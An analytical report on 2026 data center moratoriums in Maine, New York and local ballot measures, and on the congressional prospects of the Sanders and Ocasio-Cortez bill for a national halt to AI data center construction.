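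Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on April 24 because it did not exempt a $550 million data center planned at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. In her veto message (Maine Governor's Office, 2026), she agreed that a moratorium was "appropriate" given the effects of very large data centers in other states, and wrote that she would have signed the bill with that exemption. The mill had closed in 2023, and earlier attempts to redevelop the site had failed. The data center project was under contract and had received several permits. Mills expected it to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, and to reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment.

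Legislators had debated exemptions for projects in Jay and Sanford but did not add them. Melanie Sachs, the Democrat who sponsored the bill, called the veto "simply wrong" and said the governor was rejecting the advice of her own AI task force, according to Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026). Nearly all Democratic legislators had voted for the bill, but its supporters were well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, as Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) noted. Mills said she would set up a commission by executive order to study data centers.

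Mills's stated reason for the veto is believable. Jay is in her home county, and angering most of her party's legislators was unlikely to help her in a Democratic primary. Politics may still have influenced her, because she was running for the U.S. Senate and trailing Graham Platner in the primary, according to Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*.

Governor Mills favored a moratorium but did not support the state bill because it had no exemption for one project. The Sanders bill has no exemptions either, so members of Congress with half-built data center campuses in their districts would also have to choose between a moratorium and a local project.

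### New York's pause

New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would impose a one-year moratorium on certain permits for data centers of 20 MW or more. It would also create separate electricity and water rates for large data centers and require a public hearing before later permits.

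Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, neither signed nor vetoed it. On July 14 she issued a narrower pause, Executive Order No. 62, whose terms Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) sets out:

- The Department of Environmental Conservation stops issuing discretionary environmental permits for data centers able to use 50 MW or more.
- Applications that the department had accepted as complete before July 14 can proceed.
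- Local permits are unaffected, so a project that needs no discretionary state permit can go ahead.
- Data centers used mainly for medical care, education or certain research are exempt.

New York has also exempted an AI project of its own, Empire AI, a consortium that gives the state's universities computing power for AI research. The Sanders bill would not exempt such a project.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order on data centers has no fixed deadline. The moratorium ends when the Department of Public Service completes a statewide study of data centers' effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects it to last about a year, but news reports, including Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026), generally described one year as the limit.

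Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting* describes what state agencies have to do before then. They are working out how to divide grid costs, with a staff proposal due by February 12, 2027, and considering a fund through which data centers would pay for grid improvements. The environmental department has a year to review its rules on water withdrawals. The state's economic development agency has suggested that developers contribute $1 million to the host community for each MW of demand, which would be $300 million for a 300 MW data center proposed in Lysander.

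Hochul said that progress "shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" and also mentioned water and noise, according to King (2026) in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*. By May, data center developers had asked to connect nearly 12,000 MW to New York's grid. The moratorium halted $10 billion of projects, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). Business groups warned that the pause could hurt the state, Hughes and Chayes (2026) reported in *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*.

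The legislature's stricter bill could still become law. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that State Senator Kristen Gonzalez spoke at a December 2 rally where supporters pressed Hochul to sign the bill. Her signature could also delay projects between 20 and 50 MW that the July order did not cover.

Other governors were reluctant to copy New York at first. But on August 10 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, announced that the state would stop approving new data centers until it had audited connections to its grid. Like Hochul, he made the end of the pause depend on work that state officials could finish.

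### The votes of November 3

Voters settled many local disputes directly. Ballotpedia, which tracks elections, listed 41 data center measures for the November 3 general election (Greenwood, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, 2026). By November 13, voters had decided 47 measures in 2026, and 46 of the results limited development (McCauley, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, 2026). Rogelberg's Fortune article, *'Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer'* (2026), described a single pro-industry result, and Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026) quotes it as counting 45 measures "this past election".

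Part of the difference probably comes from what each source includes. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes bans, megawatt limits, zoning decisions for particular sites, agreements with developers, and nonbinding questions. Few of these are moratoriums. In some places, voters limited development by rejecting a proposal that would have encouraged it.

The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people near Fargo. Voters there rejected, by 325 to 105, a measure that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large industrial project. The measure would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data center that Applied Digital is already developing in the town (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The mayor, Blake Hankey,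 opposed the measure but objected to treating the result as a simple vote on data centers. Residents who supported the measure blamed its defeat on a campaign against it (Minot Daily News, 2026, *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*). The vote is therefore weak evidence that the town wanted more data centers.

The 46 victories are strong evidence about the places that voted, but those places are not a random sample. Towns where nobody objects have no reason to hold a vote, and opponents often have to petition for one. In Clarksville, Arkansas, for instance, residents collected 425 signatures for each of two referendums on a data center's financing.

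### After the election

Six days after the election, Edmond's council voted 5 to 0 to extend its pause until June 30, 2027. Memphis, which already had a temporary pause, continued working on permanent rules. A draft law there covers electricity and water demand, as well as the generators, substations and batteries that large sites may need.

Ballotpedia listed four more measures for December. The two in Clarksville, set for December 1, concerned up to $55 billion in bonds, not whether the data center could be built. On December 8, voters in Hollis, Maine, will consider a 180-day pause on data centers of at least 2,500 square feet. The town's board lowered that threshold from 25,000 square feet the day after the November election. On December 15, Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on a permanent ban on data centers that need 25 MW or more.

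### What the polls measured

Polls also find broad opposition, but its size varies. In March 2026, Gallup found that 70 percent of Americans opposed new AI data centers in their area. In the University of Pennsylvania survey, opposition rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in August. TechRadar reported a figure of 59 percent from the first half of the year for Americans opposed to AI data centers in their community.

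A national poll of 1,000 people usually has a margin of error of 3 or 4 percentage points, so chance alone cannot explain a gap of about 20 points between two surveys from the same season. The answers offered may explain more of it, because people with no firm opinion will often pick "neither" if it is offered and pick a side if it isn't.

All three results concern data centers near the respondents. Someone can oppose a data center near home and still want them built elsewhere, so these figures do not measure support for a national moratorium. The local ballot measures don't either, because voters were not deciding whether to stop construction in other towns.

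### How these pauses differ from the Sanders bill

The Sanders bill shares its 20 MW figure with the Maine and New York legislatures' bills, but it would work very differently:

| | Usual local pause | Maine's vetoed bill | New York's order | Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | New applications or approvals | State and local permits | Some state environmental permits | Construction and upgrades |
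| When it ends | After 6 to 12 months | November 1, 2027 | When a state study is complete | When Congress passes laws that end it |
| Projects already under way | Depends on the town | No exemption for Jay | Complete applications proceed | Work stops |
| Must lawmakers regulate AI itself first? | No | No | No | Yes |

New York's order, like the federal bill, has a condition instead of an end date. But Hochul's administration can meet the order's condition by finishing the study, and she can change the order at any time. The bill's conditions would require a majority in both chambers of Congress to agree on AI safety, workers and data centers.

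Local pauses are also easier to correct than a national one. A town council that finds it has blocked a useful project can vote again at its next meeting, and if a pause works badly in one state, others can avoid the mistake. A national halt would remove this chance to compare policies, although it would spare small towns from negotiating alone with some of the world's richest companies.

### Whether refused projects go elsewhere

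Critics say local moratoriums only move data centers to another town, and this does sometimes happen. The developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion project after opposition in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona. In August 2024, it announced a revised project near Buckeye's airport with local officials' support.

National patterns fit this explanation but do not prove it. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) reports that bans are mostly in metropolitan areas, while most new facilities are going to rural ones. Developers might be avoiding the bans, or they might have chosen rural areas anyway for cheap land and room for power lines. A better test would track how much capacity individual companies built elsewhere after a refusal, and how much later they built it.

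A local refusal may delay a project even if the company can build elsewhere, because a new site needs its own grid connection, which can take years to arrange. Delays would grow if enough places refused at once. Fewer than 2 percent of local governments are known to have paused data center projects, so developers still have many places to try, though only some have enough power.

Displacement matters much more to the sponsors than to most towns. A project that moves 50 miles away no longer affects residents who want to protect their wells and sleep through the night. Sanders wants to slow AI, so which county the computers are in makes almost no difference to him. Displacement can also be unfair, because the next site may be in a county like Hood, where officials doubt they have the power to refuse.

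A national pause would solve the problem within the United States by closing every site at once, though some construction could still move abroad if the bill's export ban allowed it. It would also take the choice away from towns such as Jay, which had worked for two years to attract a data center. Congress could address much of the unfairness without a moratorium by setting national minimum standards for noise, water and grid costs, which companies could not escape by moving to another county. Such standards would not slow AI much.

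### Local opponents and the sponsors

The sponsors and local opponents of data centers both want companies to pay for the power they use and to be open about their plans. The bill would also let communities reject data centers after the national halt ended. Data Center Watch has identified 843 opposition groups across every state except Hawaii.

Opponents of data centers do not all want the same thing. A group that objects to a noisy site may be satisfied if the developer moves it farther from houses, while the sponsors would keep construction frozen until Congress had also dealt with AI safety and jobs. Others want more than the sponsors do, such as a town that bans data centers permanently instead of setting conditions for building to resume.

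Conservative opponents of data centers, many of them rural, have the least reason to support the whole bill. Republicans have sponsored state moratoriums, and Texas's Republican governor halted approvals. But a farmer who wants the county to control its own land may not want Washington to decide what anyone can build. The bill would also require union labor agreements and a share of AI companies' wealth for the public, which many conservatives oppose on principle. The Daily Yonder, a rural news site, found that local data centers had mixed effects on how rural areas voted in November.

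Local successes could also reduce support for the federal bill. Residents who have already stopped a data center in their county have less need for a national moratorium, and those who have won strict rules may accept a data center. Voters are most likely to keep asking for a national halt if their local governments cannot or will not refuse data centers, or if they object to AI itself.

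## Support in Congress and the bill's prospects

Opposition to data centers has spread much faster among voters than support for this bill has in Congress. By early November 2026, the House bill had a reported 20 cosponsors out of 435 members, and the Senate bill had none. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which makes a hearing or even a House vote on a moratorium more likely. A moratorium still has very little chance of becoming law before 2029, because it would almost certainly need Republican votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who wants more data centers.

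### Who has signed on

Members of Congress cosponsor a bill to show that they support it. The number of cosponsors is only a rough measure of support, because members can vote against a bill they cosponsored or for one they didn't. Sponsors mostly use the number to persuade party leaders that a bill deserves time on the floor.

The June release from the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez names nine original cosponsors of H.R. 9442, all Democrats: André Carson of Indiana, Steve Cohen of Tennessee, Jesús García of Illinois, Dan Goldman of New York, Adelita Grijalva of Arizona, Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, Terri Sewell of Alabama, Rashida Tlaib of Michigan and Bonnie Watson Coleman of New Jersey. Sewell announced her support four weeks later in *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction* (Office of Rep. Terri Sewell, 2026). She first raised data centers'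 demand for water and other public resources, a concern in her district, and presented the bill as a temporary pause.

Sanders was still the only sponsor of S. 4214 at the end of August, according to the U.S. Congress record, and a count in early November also found no cosponsors. Even his more ambitious bills usually have some. Sixteen Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey, cosponsored his Medicare for All bill when he introduced it in 2017. Ocasio-Cortez's Green New Deal resolution had more than 60 House cosponsors on its first day in 2019, compared with nine for the moratorium. Neither of those earlier proposals became law. It is unclear how hard Sanders has tried to recruit other senators.

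Most bills never leave committee. In the previous Congress, members introduced more than 15,000 bills, and fewer than 300 became law. The chair decides which bills a committee takes up, and in 2026 every chair was a Republican. Ted Cruz of Texas, who favors light regulation of AI, chairs the Senate committee that holds S. 4214. The House bill must also clear the Foreign Affairs Committee, although the Speaker can give that committee a deadline.

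*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the television station WRTV, called the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber.

### Pallone's endorsement

The bill's prospects seemed to improve on June 24, the day Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in the House. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national moratorium while a subcommittee was considering milder bills. According to Siegel (2026), in *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*, he became the most powerful congressional Democrat responsible for energy and the environment to support one. Siegel and Portuondo (2026), in *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*, reported that Ocasio-Cortez said she was "surprised and very encouraged".

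Pallone was not one of the bill's original cosponsors, and he described a different moratorium. In a speech published as *Pallone Calls for National AI Data Center Moratorium at Energy Subcommittee Markup* (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, 2026), he asks for a halt until there is a way to ensure that data centers "don't harm our nation's air, water, and power bills". This covers much of condition (C) in the Sanders bill but leaves out government approval of AI products and the sharing of AI companies' wealth. A single law on pollution and electricity costs could therefore end Pallone's moratorium.

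He based his argument mainly on events in his own state, New Jersey. Asbury Park, Red Bank, Old Bridge and Sayreville, all in his district, had sought moratoriums, and New Brunswick had stopped a planned data center after residents organized against it. He also cited an estimate that customers in the PJM power market, which includes New Jersey, had paid more than $9 billion the year before because of data centers. The evidence that data centers raise bills is strongest in that market.

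By late July Pallone wanted to try regulation before a moratorium. He told Siegel that if he became chair he would start with pollution rules, standards for where data centers can go, and protections for ratepayers. If Congress could not agree on those, he said, "the possibility of a moratorium out there is certainly real". He said this was much the same as the approach in New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul had paused permits first and was now writing the rules.

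Under Pallone's approach, developers could keep building while Congress negotiated, so he would lack the leverage that a halt would give the bill's sponsors.

### Party leaders and committee chairs

A week after Pallone's speech, Siegel and Portuondo (2026) found in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* that the idea of a moratorium was gaining little support among his colleagues and was still "radioactive" for many members. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said he had not discussed it with Pallone.

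The positions of the main figures, with the posts they could hold in the new Congress, are:

| Member | Post in 2026 | Possible post from January | Position on a national halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank Pallone, Democrat | Top Democrat, House Energy and Commerce | Chair | Endorsed a moratorium on June 24; by late July wanted regulation first |
| Hakeem Jeffries, Democrat | House minority leader | Speaker | Said on June 30 that it was not a position he had "articulated at this moment" |
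| Chuck Schumer, Democrat | Senate minority leader | Majority leader | Said on July 14 that his caucus had not said "Don't build data centers" |
| Kathy Castor, Democrat | Top Democrat, House energy subcommittee | Subcommittee chair | Opposed it in June |
| Brett Guthrie, Republican | Chair, House Energy and Commerce | Top Republican | Opposed it in May, June and November |
| Josh Hawley, Republican | Senator from Missouri | Same | Called for a different moratorium on November 11 |

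Jeffries's careful wording left him room to change his mind. Schumer was firmer, but he was speaking to union leaders, and the building trades have a direct interest in data center construction. Both men made these remarks months before the election. Castor's subcommittee handles energy bills, so her opposition may be the most awkward for Pallone. She said she understood why he had endorsed a halt, since local governments in his district kept sending him resolutions against data centers.

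Democrats may also have been cautious because they feared the AI industry's campaign money. AI and cryptocurrency lobbies spent millions of dollars on several Illinois primaries in March 2026, but many of the Democrats they preferred lost, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers* (2026).

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has consistently opposed a moratorium on data centers. He criticized proposals to pause them in a speech on May 12 (Mackie, 2026, *Guthrie Pushes Summer Timeline for Bipartisan Permitting Reform*). In June his spokesperson told Siegel and Portuondo that a moratorium was "not the answer" and risked slowing American innovation in the competition with China. He was still firmly opposed on November 18, two weeks after his party lost the House (Patteson and Merino,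 2026, *Daily on Energy*).

Other Republicans saw no need to hurry. In June, Mike Lee of Utah, who chairs the Senate energy committee, said data center legislation was not then a priority. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota thought Congress could wait because federal energy regulators had just told grid operators to plan for data centers' demand, which he said gave everyone "a little bit of a breather". Pallone disagreed, because the regulators' rules could take months or years to have any effect.

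### What Hawley proposed

*In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium* (Merino, 2026) reported that on November 11 Josh Hawley became the first Republican senator to call for a federal data center moratorium. In a post on X, he listed it among the things Senate Republicans should do before losing their majority, along with defunding Planned Parenthood, suspending the gas tax and funding rural hospitals.

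Hawley's spokesperson said he wanted a moratorium until Congress passed "a bill of rights giving taxpayers guarantees of no rate increases", according to the full article on *Josh Hawley*, VoteWiser's page of news about the senator. He was not endorsing the Sanders bill, and a law on electricity rates would be enough to end the moratorium he wanted. The bill's sponsors also want rates protected, along with an export ban, a union labor requirement and sharing of AI companies' wealth, none of which Hawley's spokesperson mentioned.

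His call was also less of a change than the headlines suggested, because in June he had already told Siegel and Portuondo that "there shouldn't be any more data center development" until Congress passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, the mild House bill on electricity costs. By November he was asking for a stronger law before construction could resume.

There is little sign that Sen. Josh Hawley tried to turn the post into law. The same day, he filed four amendments to a Senate bill on permits and power lines, but his office presented them as protections for farmers and landowners. With six weeks left, an amendment to a bill that was already advancing would have been his most realistic way to force a vote on a moratorium.

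Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) suggested several senators who might join Hawley in backing a national moratorium, but most had supported narrower measures. Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, said he would "certainly support" local moratoriums. Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, called in August for a statewide one that would exempt projects that do not raise bills, pollute or depend on secret agreements. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who wrote the GRID Act with Hawley, had not publicly called for a halt. The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that a coalition demanding accountability was not the same as one "prepared to halt construction nationally".

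### What the elections changed

Democrats won a landslide majority in the House on November 3 and took the Senate. Afterward, Sanders wrote on X that most Americans wanted a data center moratorium, adding, "no more excuses, Democrats must deliver", according to Newsweek.

The result is weaker evidence for a moratorium than Sanders suggested. A Newsweek analysis cited in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) found that the lawmakers who had most strongly supported faster data center construction were the most likely to lose. But if most of them were Republicans, many would have lost anyway in a year this good for Democrats. A fairer test would compare Republicans who supported data centers with Republicans in similar districts who did not.

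Some prominent Republicans lost despite opposing data centers. Greg Abbott had stopped approvals of new data centers in Texas in August but lost the governorship to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had campaigned on reining in the industry. Mike Rogers, who had backed a moratorium, lost Michigan's Senate race. Voters may have doubted these candidates' sincerity or cared more about other issues.

The election most clearly affects who decides what Congress considers. On November 17, Food & Water Watch hosted a press conference outside the Capitol, where current and incoming House members called for Congress to pass the bill. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) names four of them, two of whom are in line for posts that could help the bill.

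Jim McGovern of Massachusetts is the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate for most major bills and decides which amendments members can offer. If he became chair, he could let the House vote on a moratorium as an amendment to another bill. But the Rules Committee works closely with the Speaker, so he would probably need Jeffries's consent.

Chellie Pingree of Maine is in line to chair the subcommittee that writes the Interior Department's budget. Congress could use a spending bill to stop the department from leasing public land for data centers or processing certain permits for them. Such a provision usually lasts one year. It would not stop a company from building on private land, and it would need the Senate's agreement and the president's signature. Pingree's own argument was that data centers were "straining our grid" and driving up costs when energy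 was already expensive in Maine.

The other two were members-elect. Adam Hamawy will take over the New Jersey seat of Bonnie Watson Coleman, an original cosponsor who is retiring, so his support would only replace hers. Will Lawrence won a competitive, Republican-held seat around Lansing, Michigan. His win is better evidence that a Democrat can support a moratorium and still win outside the party's safest districts, though one race cannot show how much the issue helped him.

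Democratic chairs will also be able to investigate. Pallone's staff spent four months in 2026 asking companies including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon about their energy use, environmental effects and work with local communities. As chair, he could subpoena companies that refused to answer. He could then get, without a new law, much of the information that the bill would require the Energy Department to publish.

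### What the bill would need to pass

S. 4214 and H.R. 9442 will lapse when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. To revive the proposal, the sponsors would have to introduce new bills, and every cosponsor would have to sign on again. At least two of the original nine, García and Watson Coleman, will no longer be in the House. The sponsors could also use the new bills to fix problems in the text, for example by adding an end date or an exception for projects already under way.

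A bill needs 218 votes to pass the House if every member votes. Ocasio-Cortez and the 20 cosponsors are less than a tenth of that. If Democrats held 240 seats, for instance, they could pass a moratorium without Republican votes even if 22 Democrats voted no. Getting a vote at all would be harder. If Jeffries refused to schedule one, supporters could force it with a discharge petition, which needs 218 signatures. Many Democrats who might vote for a moratorium would hesitate to sign a petition against their leader's wishes.

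The Senate is a much bigger obstacle because ending debate there usually takes 60 votes, even though a simple majority can pass a bill. In September, a motion to take up the Ratepayer Protection Act failed with 57 senators in favor.

Democrats had 47 seats before the election, counting Sanders and another independent, so they would have needed to gain 13 to reach 60 by themselves. They needed at least 51 to take control, because Vice President JD Vance breaks ties for the Republicans. The table gives the number of Republicans they would need for a moratorium if every member of the Democratic caucus voted for it:

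| Size of the Democratic caucus | Republicans needed to end debate (60 votes) | Republicans needed to override a veto (67 votes) |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 9 | 16 |
| 53 | 7 | 14 |
| 55 | 5 | 12 |

Democrats are unlikely to support the bill unanimously. Mark Warner and John Fetterman have both attacked the moratorium over China, and each Democrat who voted no would raise the number of Republicans needed by one. With a caucus of 53 and those two opposed, supporters would need nine Republicans to end debate. Hawley is the only Republican senator known to want a national halt, and he has not endorsed this bill.

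Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority if almost all of them agreed. They are unlikely to do that for a moratorium that the president could still veto.

Democrats could also try budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending measures by simple majority. The rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is only incidental to their purpose, so a ban on construction would very probably not qualify. In 2025 Republicans got their proposed ban on state AI laws to qualify by tying it to federal broadband money, though the ban did not become law. Democrats could more easily use reconciliation to tax data centers or end their tax breaks. A tax high enough to stop construction might slow AI without a formal ban, but Trump could veto that too.

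If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 290 House members and 67 senators, so a president can block a bill with 146 allies in the House or 34 in the Senate. Trump's term runs until January 20, 2029. He has been willing to act on electricity costs, and according to Newsweek he said he would have signed the Ratepayer Protection Act. Signing a moratorium would require a much larger change in his position.

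### What could pass instead

Observers mostly expect narrower rules. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Edwards that someone would probably introduce a similar moratorium in the new Congress, but that how much support it would gain was unclear. He thought Democrats were more likely to push for binding federal requirements, because many had rejected the Ratepayer Protection Act as too weak.

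Lauren Bridges, who studies media and technology at the University of Virginia, expects Democrats to work on three problems. To protect ratepayers, they could set separate electricity rates for data centers, impose new taxes or reduce tax breaks. They could require air-quality monitoring and water-use studies. They could also ban the nondisclosure agreements that keep residents from learning who wants to build in their town. These ideas overlap with condition (C) and the bill's reporting rules, but none would require AI products to get government approval.

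Tim Profeta of Duke University said he would not be surprised if new Democratic leaders paused data center development while they worked out how to balance competing needs. He still expected them to look for ways to let construction continue, as the Democratic governors of Virginia and New Jersey had.

Even these narrower rules may not become law. They would face the same 60-vote rule and the same president as a halt, and Siegel judged in July that aggressive regulation of data centers was unlikely to pass under divided government. But Republicans would have to concede less to support them than to support a halt. Hawley already supports the GRID Act, which has strict electricity rules, and all but three of the House members who voted on the Ratepayer Protection Act supported it. The most likely major result before 2029 is a law that makes data centers pay more of their costs.

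Democrats also have leverage because technology companies and the White House want faster permits and a federal law that overrides state AI laws. Both would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and from January both would also have to pass a House that Democrats control. Pallone could refuse to move such legislation unless it includes strong rules on electricity bills and pollution. That threat is more credible than his threat of a moratorium, because Democrats can block a bill by themselves but cannot enact one.

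Some companies may therefore hope for a deal before January. In the MoveOn petition *Tell Schumer and Jeffries*, rural organizers complain that the outgoing Senate voted six days after the election to advance a "data center fast track bill", probably the permitting and transmission bill that Hawley tried to amend. If it passed in December, Democrats would have less to bargain with when they took over.

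In 2027, the first useful sign of the moratorium's prospects will be whether any senator joins Sanders on a new bill. The next would be a House vote on an amendment, which would show how many Democrats support the moratorium even if the amendment failed. A hundred votes in favor would give Jeffries a reason to take the idea seriously, while 30 would suggest that the election had changed little.

The sponsors' best chance of passing a moratorium would come in 2029, under a president who supported one. They would still need 60 senators or a change in the Senate's rules. By then companies will have finished many of the 274 campuses under construction in November 2026, so the same bill would freeze American computing capacity at a much higher level than it would have in 2026.
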